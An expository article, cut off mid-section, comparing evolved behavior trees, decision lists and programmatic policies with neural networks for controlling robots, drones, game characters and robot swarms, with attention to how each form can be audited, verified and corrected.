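# Evolved behavior trees and other readable policies compared with neural networks for controlling agents

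## Policies, readable forms, and what an audit needs

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action from what it observes. The agent may be a robot, a character in a video game or a program that defends a computer network. It may observe a few sensor readings or a whole screen, and its actions may be steering angles or button presses. A neural policy uses a trained neural network to compute the action, while a readable policy uses explicit rules, a tree or a program. "Readable" refers only to the policy's form, so a tree with ten thousand branches counts as readable even if no one could follow it.

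Engineers write some readable policies by hand. Others come from genetic programming, a search that breeds programs or trees by selection, recombination and random change, or from distillation, which trains a simple policy to imitate a neural one. The main argument for readable policies is that an engineer can check their rules for mistakes before the agent acts on them. The main argument against them is performance, because neural networks have learned tasks for which nobody has managed to write good rules.

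### How a neural policy comes about

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard formulation. At each time step the agent finds itself in a state s, takes an action a, receives a numerical reward r and arrives in a new state s′. The aim is a policy that maximizes the expected total reward, or return. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action a in state s, and corrects it after every step:

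Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

The term in brackets is the difference between a new estimate (the reward just received plus the value of the best next action) and the old one. The learning rate α sets the size of each correction, and the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. The policy then picks the action with the highest Q. A table can store the Q values if the task has few states, but it would be far too large for camera images or continuous readings, so a neural network replaces it. The network passes the observation through layers of weighted sums and outputs either the Q values or the action itself. Training gradually adjusts the weights to improve those outputs.

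Training a neural network produces a long list of numbers. Because training optimizes only for return, a rule such as "turn back when the battery is low" need not be stored in one place where a reader could find it. The network may well behave as if it followed that rule, but an engineer has to run it on many inputs or study its internal activity to find out.

### Lists, trees and programs

A decision list is an ordered list of if-then rules in which the first rule that matches sets the action. The teleo-reactive program, which Nils Nilsson introduced at Stanford in 1994, is a variety used in robotics. The robot checks the conditions continuously, and an action lasts only as long as its condition remains the first true one on the list. In a decision tree, the answer to each test leads either to another test or to a leaf, which specifies the action.

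A programmatic policy is a program, usually in a small language made for the task. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print a very short one for MountainCar, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine must rock its way out of a valley. From the car's position p and velocity v the program computes three scores and takes the action with the highest:

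```
push left:   0.969p - 30.830v + 0.575
no push:    -0.205p + 22.592v - 0.63
push right: -0.763p +  8.237v + 0.054
```

At p = −0.5 and v = 0, the scores are about 0.09, −0.53 and 0.44, so the car pushes right. A reader can check this with a calculator, but it is much harder to tell from the nine coefficients whether the car will ever leave the valley.

### Inside a behavior tree

Behavior trees originated in the computer-game industry, where programmers wanted to assemble characters from parts they could test and reuse. Colledanchise and Ögren (2017), in *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI*, contrast them with the older finite state machine, in which the agent is in one state at a time and arrows specify when it moves to another. If each of n activities must be able to interrupt every other, the machine needs n(n − 1) arrows, and an engineer who removes one activity has to revise every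 arrow that led to it. A task in a behavior tree returns a status to the node above it, which determines what happens next, so the task contains no reference to the one that follows.

Each node in a behavior tree returns one of three statuses: success, failure or running. The leaves are conditions and actions. A condition checks a proposition and returns success if it is true and failure if it is false. An action carries out a command and returns running while the work is under way, success when it is complete, and failure if it cannot be completed.

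Control moves through the tree in ticks. The root sends out a tick at regular intervals, and a node executes only when a tick reaches it. The inner nodes route the tick, and two kinds do most of the work:

- A **sequence** node ticks its children from left to right for as long as they succeed. The first child to return failure or running ends the pass, and the sequence returns that same status. It returns success only when every child has succeeded.
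- A **fallback** node ticks its children from left to right for as long as they fail. It stops at the first child that returns success or running and passes that status up. It returns failure only when every child has failed.

A sequence therefore means "do all of these in order", and a fallback means "try these until one works". The classical set also includes two rarer kinds of node. A parallel node ticks all N of its children and succeeds when a chosen number M of them succeed. A decorator has one child and changes the status that child returns or limits its ticks, for instance by turning success into failure or giving up after a set number of seconds.

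Every tick starts at the root, so the agent re-checks the conditions to the left of its current action, and an action that no longer receives ticks stops. Colledanchise and Ögren illustrate this with a robot that carries a ball to a bin. Someone takes the ball out of the gripper and drops it in view of the camera. On the next tick, the condition "ball close" fails, so the tick reaches "approach ball" instead of "approach bin", without anyone having specified a transition between the two actions.

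### One robot in three forms

Consider a delivery robot that must steer around obstacles, recharge when its battery falls to 20 percent, and otherwise deliver its parcel. As a decision list its policy has three lines:

```
1. if an obstacle is ahead           -> steer around it
2. if the battery is at 20% or less  -> go to the charger and recharge
3. otherwise                         -> deliver the parcel
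```

As a decision tree it has two tests and three leaves:

```
obstacle ahead?
   yes: steer around it
   no:  battery at 20% or less?
           yes: go to the charger and recharge
           no:  deliver the parcel
```

As a behavior tree it needs three inner nodes:

```
SEQUENCE
   FALLBACK
      condition: path clear?
      action:    steer around the obstacle
   FALLBACK
      condition: battery above 20%?
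      action:    go to the charger and recharge
   action: deliver the parcel
```

Suppose the battery is at 60 percent and nothing blocks the way. The tick passes through the root sequence to the first fallback, which ticks "path clear?". The condition returns success, so the fallback does too, without ticking the steering action. The sequence moves on to the second fallback, where "battery above 20%?" also succeeds. The tick then reaches "deliver the parcel". This action returns running, so the root does too, and the robot drives towards the address.

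Later, the battery has dropped to 19 percent and the path is still clear. The first fallback succeeds as before. In the second, "battery above 20%?" returns failure, so the fallback ticks its next child, "go to the charger and recharge", which returns running. The fallback returns running to the root sequence, which ends its pass there. The delivery action receives no tick, so it stops, and the robot turns towards the charger.

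The three forms select the same action in every situation while the steering and recharging actions are under way, but they differ when an action fails. If boxes block the robot on all sides, the steering action returns failure, the first fallback has no other child to try, and the whole tree returns failure. An engineer can add a third child to that fallback, "stop and call an operator", without changing the rest of the tree. In a decision tree, the leaves return no information, which Colledanchise and Ögren list as the form's main disadvantage, so the engineer would need to add a test to detect that steering had failed.

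### What the forms can express

Colledanchise and Ögren prove that behavior trees generalize several older ways of organizing an agent's decisions, by showing how to rewrite each as a behavior tree. Take a decision tree that tests P and continues with subtree A if P is true and subtree B if it is false. The equivalent is

Fallback(Sequence(P, A), B)

on the condition that every action always returns running. If P is true, the sequence ticks A, receives running, and the fallback stops there. If P is false, the sequence fails and the fallback ticks B. The condition on the actions is necessary because an A that could fail would send the tick on to B even though P was true. A teleo-reactive list with conditions c₁ to cₘ and actions a₁ to aₘ becomes Fallback(Sequence(c₁, a₁), …, Sequence(cₘ, aₘ)). The subsumption architecture, Rodney Brooks's design in which controllers of higher priority override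 lower ones, becomes a single fallback over the controllers, each returning failure when it does not need to act.

Behavior trees generalize the simpler forms, but they cannot express more policies than those forms with the same access to memory. Biggar, Zamani and Shames (2021) show this in *An expressiveness hierarchy of Behavior Trees and related architectures*. They treat a policy as a function f from the whole sequence of inputs so far to an action, and call it reactive if only the latest input matters, so that f(x₀, …, xₙ) = r(xₙ) for some function r. Without extra variables, teleo-reactive lists, decision trees and behavior trees can each produce every reactive policy and nothing else, which makes them strictly less expressive than finite state machines. If policies can write to a variable and read it back later, all these forms, including state machines, are equally expressive. The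 delivery robot that calls an operator is consistent with this result because Biggar and colleagues count "the steering action returned failure" as an input, and a decision list with access to that input can have a rule for it.

Two forms that can express the same policies may differ greatly in the length they need to do so. The proof for lists uses one rule for each possible input, which gives more than a million rules for 20 yes-or-no conditions. Biggar and colleagues do not expect such a conversion to make a policy more readable.

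Memory also makes a policy harder to read. Biggar and colleagues define an architecture as readable if its visual structure corresponds closely to the behavior it produces. A behavior tree that imitates a state machine through a stored variable is not readable by this definition, because the order of its subtrees means nothing and no subtree makes sense alone. A condition can also depend on memory without appearing to. Given the rule "if have opened door, walk through", an observer who sees the robot in front of an open door must know who opened it to predict whether the robot will go through.

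Many practical trees use memory nodes, for example a sequence that skips children that have already succeeded. Colledanchise and Ögren regard these nodes as shorthand, because an ordinary tree with some auxiliary conditions can do the same. Biggar and colleagues prove that trees with memory nodes lie strictly between memoryless trees and state machines in expressiveness. The two positions are compatible because the auxiliary conditions record what happened earlier, which gives the ordinary tree the memory that memoryless trees lack.

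### Four things an auditor may want

An auditor, meaning anyone who has to check an agent's policy, may want to predict what the agent will do in a given situation, find out why it did something, prove that some property holds in every situation, or correct a fault in the policy. A policy can be well suited to one of these purposes and poorly suited to another.

**Predicting an action** is the purpose closest to what Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and the model and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Lipton notes that this can mean either a short computation for a single decision or a small model overall. In a balanced decision tree with 1,024 leaves, for example, reaching an action takes 10 tests, while the whole tree contains 1,023. Those 10 tests are enough to predict what the agent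 will do next, but checking whether it ever does something dangerous requires reading the rest of the tree too. Lipton concludes that no form is intrinsically interpretable, and that a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

Kohler and colleagues measured both senses. They distilled neural policies into roughly 40,000 smaller ones, wrote these out as plain Python with every operation spelled out, and recorded the time per decision and the size in bytes. On their classic control tasks, trees took less time per decision than networks, but a network could be smaller than a tree with a similar number of parameters. Processor time is a stand-in for a person's effort, and experiments with human readers test readability more directly.

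Both senses also assume that the reader understands the leaves. A leaf with a plain label such as "Path clear?" may stand for a neural network that processes camera images, in which case the tree can be called a hybrid. Hand-written actions can be just as unclear. Colledanchise and Ögren give the example of an action named "unlock door". If the door is already unlocked, the action might return success at once, or it might try to turn the key and fail, and the drawing of the tree does not show which. They fix this by putting an explicit condition, "door unlocked?", next to the action.

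**Tracing a past decision** requires a record of what the agent observed. For a memoryless policy, the record of one moment is enough. If the log shows a clear path and a battery at 19 percent, the auditor can follow the tick through the delivery tree and see that the battery condition sent the robot to the charger. A policy with memory also requires the stored values or the full history. An engineer can replay a neural policy in the same way, and it will output the same action given the same input, weights and any random draws. But the replay consists of many multiplications, none of which corresponds to a reason such as "battery low".

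**Proving a property** means showing that it holds over a whole range of situations, which testing alone cannot do. Colledanchise and Ögren prove that a robot with a certain tree never runs out of power. The tree's root is a sequence whose first child, a subtree called "guarantee power supply", takes over when the battery falls to 20 percent. The robot is never more than 100 units from the charger. On the way back it covers one unit per step and loses 0.1 points of charge, so the longest trip uses 10 points. If the rest of the tree changes the robot's position and charge by less than 5 in any step, the battery is above 15 when the subtree takes over and above 5 when the robot reaches the charger. The proof requires nothing else of the rest of the tree, which could contain anything, including a neural network.

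The proof does not apply to the delivery robot, because its obstacle branch comes before its recharging branch, and an obstacle that keeps the robot busy for long enough will drain the battery. An engineer could put the recharging branch first, but then the action that drives the robot to the charger must also avoid obstacles. The tree does not show how that action works, and the proof would need a limit on how long the detours can last.

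Neural policies can also be formally verified. Kohler and colleagues gave a solver questions of the form "is there a state within these bounds in which the policy outputs an action within those bounds?", such as whether a lunar lander close to the ground could push itself downwards. They generated 500 random questions per task and found that the time needed to rule out such a state rose steeply as the networks grew. They did not time the trees, because verifying trees requires different software. Their results are therefore evidence for keeping policies small, but do not show whether a tree is easier to verify than a network of the same size.

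The tree structure should help most with **correcting a fault**. All three forms of the delivery robot's policy have the same fault. Once the battery reaches 21 percent at the charger, the battery condition succeeds and the robot drives off, then returns almost immediately. The power-supply subtree of Colledanchise and Ögren avoids this. Away from the charger, it returns success as long as the charge is above 20 percent, but at the charger, only when the battery is full. Copying that condition into the delivery tree changes one leaf. The policy stays memoryless because the condition uses the robot's position instead of a stored variable.

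Other edits have effects that are harder to foresee. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) cut branches from large distilled trees in batches. They re-ran the policy after each batch, kept the cuts only if the reward stayed above a floor, and recorded every step. On a lunar-landing task, the average reward was about 237 with 1,024 leaves, 138 with 116 leaves, and 206 with 32 leaves. Some of the drop and recovery may be chance, because the rewards vary widely. Even so, nobody could have predicted it by looking at the branches, so an auditor who edits a tree of that size needs the results of re-running the policy as much as a diagram of the tree.

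### Running the agent or describing it

All four purposes require that the inspected policy be the one that controls the agent, but often it is not. Saulières sorts the research on interpretable policies into 54 works in which the agent learns a single policy in an understandable form and 34 that fit a second, simpler model to an opaque policy. The second model can either replace the opaque policy or describe it while the opaque policy still controls the agent.

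When a tree is used to describe a network that controls an agent, it correctly predicts the agent's decisions only where it agrees with the network. The share of decisions on which the two agree is the tree's fidelity, and a fidelity of 99 percent still leaves about two disagreements in an episode of 200 steps. A proof about the tree does not apply to the network, and editing the tree does not change the agent's behavior. Lipton also warns that explanations produced after the fact can be plausible but wrong. One system he discusses trained a second model on human players' explanations to put a learning agent's strategy into words. Those words could sound convincing without describing how the agent made its decisions.

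Ringer and Tokic's results show that a tree can earn a very different reward from the network it imitates. On one version of the lunar-landing task, the network averaged 149 and the tree 233. When the network is in control, such a tree is a misleading account of it because the tree lands more skilfully. On balancing a pole, the rewards were close, at 500 for the network and 488 for the tree, though similar rewards do not guarantee similar actions.

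When the tree itself controls the agent, fidelity is no longer a problem, because the auditor reads, verifies or edits the agent's actual policy. But the tree can earn less reward than a neural network. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the network scored 8,898 and the tree 5,023. On the two-legged Walker2d, the network scored 3,917 and the tree 1,815. Ringer and Tokic suspect that their limit of 1,024 leaves was too low for these tasks, so a tree that matched the network would probably need more leaves than that.

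## A behavior tree evolved to fly a small drone

Ringer and Tokic pruned trees that were copies of neural policies, but an evolutionary search can also build a tree without a network to imitate. In *Behaviour Trees for Evolutionary Robotics*, Scheper, Tijmons and colleagues (2014) evolved a tree for the DelFly Explorer, a 20-gram flapping-wing drone from Delft University of Technology. The drone had to search a square room for an open window and fly out through it. They describe the experiment as the first to put an evolved behavior tree on a real robot.

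The DelFly carries two small cameras, six centimeters apart. An object appears in slightly different places in the two images, and this shift, the disparity, grows as the object gets closer. Software on board reduces the images to four numbers, and the tree receives nothing else:

- the total disparity, which is high near a wall
- the difference in disparity between the left and right of the image
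- the window response, which is lower the more certain the detector is that a window is in view
- the horizontal position of the window in the image

The tree also uses few node types. Its inner nodes are sequences and fallbacks (called selectors in the paper). A condition checks whether one of the four numbers is above or below a threshold, and the only action sets the rudder, which determines how sharply the drone turns. Actions always return success, and the tree has no running status or explicit memory. The tree did not control height. The simulator held it constant, and in the real flights a person kept the drone at the window's height.

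### How the search works

Genetic programming repeats a cycle of testing and breeding. In the DelFly experiment it went as follows.

1. **Random trees.** The program creates 100 trees by filling in nodes at random, with at most six levels below the root and six children per inner node. These first trees had about 5,000 nodes on average.
2. **Simulated flights.** Each tree steers a simulated drone six times, from different positions and headings, in a room of 8 by 8 meters. A flight ends when the drone passes through the window, crashes or has flown for 100 seconds.
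3. **Fitness.** A flight through the window scores 1. Any other flight scores 1/(1 + 3d), where d is the distance in meters between the drone's final position and the center of the window. A flight that ends one meter away scores 0.25, and one that ends three meters away scores 0.1. The tree's fitness is its average over the six flights.
4. **Selection.** To choose a parent, the program draws six trees at random and normally takes the fittest. A mediocre tree can therefore become a parent if it meets weak competition, which keeps some variety in the population.
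5. **Crossover.** Two parents exchange randomly chosen subtrees and so produce two children. Crossover supplies 80 percent of the new population.
6. **Mutation.** The program alters some nodes at random. Usually it gives a leaf a new threshold or rudder setting, but one time in five it replaces the node with a whole random subtree.

The new trees then go through the simulated flights, and the cycle repeats for up to 150 generations, or about 90,000 flights in all. The partial scores in the third step guide the search early on, when few trees reach the window. An early version of the search drew new starting positions in every generation, which made it impossible to tell a better tree from one with easier starts. The final version replaces a starting position only after all the best trees succeed from it.

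The two parent trees below are small to make crossover easy to follow. They are made up, but they use the same kinds of node as the DelFly's trees. Arrows mark the parts that crossover swaps.

```
PARENT 1                              PARENT 2
FALLBACK                              FALLBACK
   SEQUENCE                              SEQUENCE                   <--
      condition: wall near?                 condition: window seen?
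      action:    hard right                 action:    left
   action: straight          <--         action: hard left
   action: slight right

CHILD 1                               CHILD 2
FALLBACK                              FALLBACK
   SEQUENCE                              action: straight
      condition: wall near?              action: hard left
      action:    hard right
   SEQUENCE
      condition: window seen?
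      action:    left
   action: slight right
```

Parent 1 avoids walls but ignores windows. Parent 2 turns left when it detects a window and otherwise circles. Child 1 avoids walls, responds to windows and has a sensible default otherwise. Child 2 flies straight into a wall because "straight" always returns success, so the fallback never ticks anything after it. Child 2 would score badly and probably leave no descendants.

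Behavior trees suit this kind of breeding because every node returns one of the same few statuses, so any subtree can go in any position. *Learning of Behavior Trees for Autonomous Agents* (Colledanchise, Parasuraman and Ögren, 2015) gives this as a reason to evolve trees, since swapping subtrees cannot break the logic of the program. A swap can still produce a useless policy, as Child 2 shows.

### Bloat

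In Parent 1, "slight right" never receives a tick, because "straight" comes before it and always succeeds. Such a branch does not affect the flight, so it does not lower the fitness, and crossover copies it along with the useful parts. These dead branches accumulate over many generations, which researchers call bloat. Some become useful later, as this one does in Child 1. But they make the tree harder to read, because a reader has to work through each one to find out that it does nothing.

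The usual remedy is to penalize large trees. *EvolvingBehavior* (Partlan, Soto and colleagues, 2022) lets game designers subtract fitness according to the number of nodes. *A Framework for Learning Behavior Trees in Collaborative Robotic Applications* (2023) includes a size term in the fitness and also bans certain patterns, such as identical nodes side by side or a sequence directly under another sequence.

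Scheper and colleagues favored smaller trees during selection rather than adding a size term to the DelFly fitness function. When two trees drawn for selection had equal fitness, the smaller ranked higher, and when the runner-up was smaller than the winner, the runner-up became the parent. The average tree first grew from 5,000 nodes to 7,000, then shrank to about 1,000 by generation 50 and to fewer than 150 by the end. The best trees reached a success rate of about 80 percent early on, so the later generations mainly made them smaller.

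The best tree of the last generation had 32 nodes. Removing every node that had no effect on the behavior left 8. Three quarters of the tree was therefore bloat, even after 150 generations of selection for small size. This pruning was safer than Ringer and Tokic's, which removed branches that the policy was using.

### The evolved tree against a hand-written one

The eight remaining nodes produce three behaviors. The drone turns slightly right by default, turns right as hard as it can when a wall is near, and turns moderately left when it detects a window. It does not use the window's position in the image, so it can drift off center, lose sight of the window and start a wall-avoidance turn too late.

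For comparison, the authors wrote a tree by hand, with 22 nodes according to their text and 26 according to their results table. It steers to keep the window in the middle of the image, goes straight when nothing is near, turns left or right to avoid walls, and holds its turn when a wall is very close. Over 250 random starts in simulation, the hand-written tree got through the window 82 percent of the time and the evolved tree 88 percent.

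However, the evolved tree's lead was over a hand-written tree with a known, repairable flaw. The hand-written tree can turn either way, so in a corner it may turn back and forth until it crashes. The authors knew of published methods to correct this but left the flaw in because they considered it typical of human design.

The evolved tree was also slower, taking 40 seconds on average to the other tree's 32, and it approached the window at a sharper angle and passed closer to the edge. The fitness function rewarded only getting through the window, so nothing in the search favored a cleaner approach.

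### Crossing the reality gap

The reality gap, the loss of performance when a policy made in simulation runs on a real robot, was large here. The simulator used a model of an older drone, the DelFly II, and the model was based on its designers' intuition. The real DelFly Explorer could turn in a radius of 0.5 meters instead of 1.25, and its control surfaces responded in less than half the simulated time and unevenly to left and right. Drafts near the window pushed the drone sideways, and the test room measured 5 by 5 meters instead of 8 by 8. Neither tree got the real drone through the window at first. *Abstraction as a Tool to Bridge the Reality Gap in Evolutionary Robotics*, a doctoral thesis (Scheper, 2019), reports an initial success rate of 0 percent for the evolved tree.

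The authors began by adjusting the final approach to the window, which did not help. The approach works only if the preceding wall-avoidance turn has left the drone in a suitable place. They then changed their aim and tried to make each behavior look the way it had in simulation. For the evolved tree this took three changes:

- **Window detection.** The tree responded to a window only when the detector was very certain, at a value of 69. In the real room the detector never reached that certainty. The authors relaxed the threshold until the window triggered the node but other parts of the room were unlikely to.
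- **Distance from the wall.** The simulated drone began its avoidance turn about 4 meters from the wall. The authors changed the disparity threshold so that the real drone would begin at about 2.5 meters, in proportion to the smaller room.
- **Sharpness of the turn.** They scaled the hard right turn down until its radius matched the one in simulation.

The researchers could tell from the tree which node governed which part of the flight, but they could not get the right values from it. The figure of 4 meters, for instance, came from plotting simulated flight paths. The plots also revealed an assumption that is not written in any node, and that an auditor with only the eight nodes could easily miss. The drone turns at a fixed distance from the wall, which lines it up with a window in the middle of a wall in a square room. The researchers expected it to have more trouble with an off-center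 window or a room of another size.

After the adjustments, each tree made 26 test flights.

| | Hand-written tree | Evolved tree |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 22 or 26 | 8 after pruning |
| Success in simulation | 82% | 88% |
| Flights needed for adjustment | 8 | 3 |
| Success in real flights | 46% (12 of 26) | 54% (14 of 26) |
| Average angle of approach, real flights | 16° | 37° |

In the real room, the evolved tree succeeded in two more flights than the hand-written tree, a difference that could easily be chance. The hand-written tree got caught in corners four times, while the evolved tree never did. If that fault had been fixed and those four flights had succeeded, the hand-written tree would have led by 16 to 14. The evidence is stronger that a few changes by hand took both trees from no successes to about half, and that the smaller tree needed less than half as many tuning flights.

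### The missing neural policy

Scheper and colleagues did not test a neural policy on the DelFly task, in simulation or in the real room. They argue that a designer cannot easily adjust a network by hand, so would have to retrain it to close the gap between simulation and reality. As evidence, they cite an earlier experiment on robot swarms, in which a neural policy lost much more of its performance on real robots than a state machine did.

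Some results in the thesis complicate the argument. Scheper evolved two neural policies to move three quadcopters into formation. One set the rotor speeds directly, and the other set a desired velocity that a conventional feedback controller converted into rotor speeds. Both succeeded in simulation, but only the second worked on the real quadcopters, where it behaved almost exactly as it had in simulation. A neural policy can therefore cross the reality gap without anyone reading it, if its outputs do not depend on fine details of the simulator.

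The DelFly tree's output was the rudder setting, which did depend on such details. Scheper and colleagues concede that the tree might have transferred better if it had set the turn rate, with a feedback controller beneath it. Scheper still maintains in the thesis that the evolved behavior would have been useless on the real drone if nobody had been able to read it. That is true of the tree as it stood, but the researchers did not try the obvious alternative of correcting the simulator's turn radius and evolving again. A fair test of readability would give a network the same four numbers and the same rudder, and its designers the same few flights to repair it.

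*Evo-RL* (Hallawa, Born and colleagues, 2020) compared evolved behavior trees with neural policies on equal terms, though only in simulation. The tasks were CartPole, which involves balancing a pole, and Acrobot, in which a two-part arm must swing itself upwards. The neural policies were trained with PPO and DQN, two standard methods, and each method had a budget of 60,000 trial runs. In some experiments, the reward was withheld in a share of the states during learning, to imitate problems in which nobody can say how good every situation is. Higher scores are better, and a policy solves CartPole at 195 and Acrobot at −100.

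| Task | Evolved tree | PPO | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, reward in all states | 140.9 | 195.2 | 195.5 |
| CartPole, no reward in 30% of states | 155.1 | 114.6 | 142.9 |
| Acrobot, reward in all states | −109.5 | −99.0 | −99.7 |
| Acrobot, no reward in 30% of states | −99.1 | −299.7 | −99.7 |

With all the rewards in place, the neural policies solved both CartPole and Acrobot, and the trees solved neither. When some rewards were removed, PPO got much worse and the trees did not, probably because the evolutionary search ranks a tree by its total score and does not learn from each step. On CartPole the standard errors are around 20 points, so the trees' lead there may be due to chance. On Acrobot the trees clearly beat PPO but only tied with DQN. The best results came from combining an evolved tree, which handled some states, with a learning algorithm, which handled the rest.

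### Evolved trees for game characters

Researchers had evolved behavior trees for games before anyone tried it on a robot. In a game, the program can have access to the exact state of the world, and a failed trial uses only computing time. In 2010 Lim, Baumgarten and Colton, in *Evolving Behaviour Trees for the Commercial Game DEFCON*, built a player for a strategy game about missile warfare. They evolved separate trees for placing missile silos, placing radar stations, moving fleets and timing attacks, then combined the best of each. Before evolution, the player made random choices and won about 3 percent of its games against the game's built-in opponent. Afterwards it won 55 percent of 200 games, which is not statistically different from an even match. The two sides always started from the same territories, and the researchers warn that the trees may have been overfitted to this one opponent.

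Nicolau, Perez-Liebana and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary Behavior Tree Approaches for Navigating Platform Games*, measured that kind of overfitting in a version of Super Mario Bros. They trained trees on various selections of levels and tested them on new levels. Trees trained on a single set of ten levels scored 21,668 on average, slightly less than a simple fixed routine for running to the right (21,790). Trees trained on five sets, one of which changed in every generation, scored 26,629. The trees trained on unchanging levels also kept growing, and Nicolau and colleagues take this as a further sign of overfitting.

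Adding a hand-built component helped more than any change in training. When a standard path-finding algorithm handled navigation and only the reactions to enemies and hazards were evolved, the best average rose to 42,617. The path-finding algorithm alone scored 31,174. A tree without path-finding had come fourth of eight in the 2010 Mario AI Competition.

Nicolau and colleagues also found that when evolution could combine nodes freely, most of the resulting trees were badly organized and hard for a person to follow. They then imposed a layout with a fallback node at the root and, under it, blocks of one or two conditions followed by actions. This layout is close to a decision list, and much of the readability they report comes from it.

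Partlan and colleagues looked more closely at what a person can learn from an evolved tree. They evolved zombies for a three-dimensional survival game, on three maps, each with three different numbers of human characters, and compared them with zombies that three of the researchers designed by hand. The evolved trees had a median score of 434, against −598 for trees that changed at random without selection. With only nine conditions, however, there was no statistically significant difference between the evolved trees and either the random ones or two of the three hand-made trees. The third hand-made tree did significantly better than the evolved trees, with the help of a custom node that the search did not have.

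One of the researchers then read the trees to find out why the zombies behaved as they did. Some kept running into obstacles during a chase because their trees contained a "move toward" node, which sends the zombie straight at the target, where others had a "move to" node, which plans a path. One group ignored the player because its tree contained only nodes for wandering. The researcher also found a tree in which only 3 of 15 nodes mattered, despite the size penalty. The trees were small, and the researcher was a developer of the tool who had programmed game characters professionally, so other people might have found the work harder.

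Being able to read the evolved trees did not make up for a badly chosen fitness function. The function rewarded zombies for searching near where they had last seen a player, yet none of the most successful trees did this. Partlan and colleagues conclude that they had not tuned the function well enough, and they expect game designers to have the same trouble.

### Robots since the DelFly

Evolved trees have reached robotics slowly. *Learning Behavior Trees with Genetic Programming in Unpredictable Environments* (2020) describes trees that evolved in a fast, simplified simulator and then solved the same task in a physics simulator, even when gripping, localization or navigation sometimes failed. The paper leaves tests on a real robot and a comparison with hand-written trees for later work. *Automatic Robot Task Planning by Integrating Large Language Model with Genetic Programming* (2025) adds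 a language model to the search for robot behavior trees.

According to *Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees* (2026), several studies have evolved trees that outperform manual designs, but game benchmarks are still more common than tests on robots. An efficient search also typically needs constraints on the trees it can build, such as the fixed layout in the Mario experiments. Tighter constraints can speed up learning but may make the search fail on some tasks.

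## Robot swarms: evolved networks against assembled trees and state machines

The DelFly experiment had no neural policy to compare with the evolved tree, but Mauro Birattari's group at the Université libre de Bruxelles has for years compared neural policies with readable ones on swarms of small wheeled robots. Every robot in such a swarm runs the same policy and reacts only to what it senses nearby. The mission is set for the whole group ("gather in one place"), and there is no general method for working out what each robot should do to achieve it. The researchers therefore let a computer search for a policy in simulation, then run the result unaltered on twenty real robots.

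The robot is the e-puck, which is 7 centimeters wide. It has eight sensors for obstacles, eight for light, and three that detect whether the floor is black, gray or white. An extra board counts the other e-pucks within 0.7 meters and estimates their direction. The policy reads these values and sets the speeds of the two wheels ten times a second.

Two missions, foraging and aggregation, recur in these studies. In foraging, a robot collects an imaginary item by driving onto a black patch and delivers it by driving onto the nest, a white area with a light behind it. The score is the number of deliveries. In aggregation, the floor has two black patches, and the score is the share of the swarm on the more crowded patch when time runs out.

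### Evolving weights or assembling modules

*AutoMoDe-Chocolate* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2015) describes EvoStick, the group's standard neural method. EvoStick evolves a very small network with 24 inputs, two outputs, no hidden layer and 50 weights. Each wheel speed depends on one weighted sum of the sensor readings plus a constant. The search starts with 100 random networks and tests each in ten simulated missions. It keeps the best 20 and produces 80 new ones by adding random numbers to the weights of those 20. With a budget of 200,000 simulated missions, the cycle runs about 200 times.

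The alternative is AutoMoDe (automatic modular design), which Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues introduced in 2014. They wrote twelve modules by hand, without a particular mission in mind. Six are behaviors: explore, stop, move towards or away from the light, and move towards or away from other robots. All except "stop" include obstacle avoidance. The other six are conditions. Five test for a black, gray or white floor or for many or few neighbors, and the sixth comes true at random with a fixed probability.

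Vanilla and Chocolate, two versions of AutoMoDe, connect these modules into a probabilistic finite state machine with at most four states and four exits per state. Francesca and colleagues give a small example:

```
STATE 0: move towards other robots
   floor is black             -> state 1
STATE 1: stop
   25% chance at every step   -> state 0
   floor is gray              -> state 0
```

Each step lasts a tenth of a second, so a reader can work out that a robot on a black patch will stand still for 0.4 seconds on average. The reader would find it much harder to tell whether twenty such robots would end up on the same patch.

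Maple assembles the same modules into a behavior tree. Kuckling, Ligot and colleagues introduced it in *Behavior Trees as a Control Architecture in the Automatic Modular Design*. The root is a sequence with memory, which resumes at the child that was running on the last tick. Under it are up to four fallbacks, each with one condition and one behavior. The nearest Maple equivalent of the state machine above would be:

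```
SEQUENCE WITH MEMORY
   FALLBACK
      condition: floor black?
      action:    move towards other robots
   FALLBACK
      condition: 25% chance
      action:    stop
```

The behaviors always return "running", never "success" or "failure", so each continues until the condition next to it becomes true. The tree cannot include the rule about the gray floor, because only one condition can end each behavior.

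Chocolate and Maple also share a search algorithm, Iterated F-race. It draws a random set of candidate policies and tests them all in simulated missions with different starting positions. As results come in, it drops any candidate that is significantly worse than another. When the race ends, the algorithm draws new candidates that resemble the survivors and starts another race. Vanilla differs from Chocolate only in that it runs a single race.

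### From the simulator to the arena

Ligot, Kuckling and colleagues (2020) compared Maple, Chocolate and EvoStick in *Automatic modular design of robot swarms using behavior trees*, an extended version of the first Maple paper. Each method produced ten policies per mission, using up to 50,000 simulated runs to design each policy. The researchers then ran every policy once in simulation and once on the real swarm.

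In the aggregation task, EvoStick was significantly better than both modular methods in simulation but significantly worse on the real robots. Its simulated robots followed the wall and then turned towards others that had already found a patch. The real ones stayed near the wall, and those that found a patch soon left it. The modular methods' performance dropped less from simulation to reality, but no method got the real robots to settle on one patch.

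In foraging, the three methods scored about the same in simulation. All three performed worse on the real robots, and EvoStick's performance dropped the most. In simulation, its robots drove in circles that passed through a food source and the nest. In the real arena, the circles shrank and the robots gathered near the light.

EvoStick is a basic method, so a better neural one might have closed the gap. Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, comparing nine neural methods with Chocolate and a random walk. The nine included versions of CMA-ES and xNES, which are more advanced evolutionary algorithms, and of NEAT, which evolves the network's connections as well as its weights. The five missions included entering a shelter and driving through a gate in the right direction. Each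 method designed ten policies per mission, using 200,000 simulated runs for each policy.

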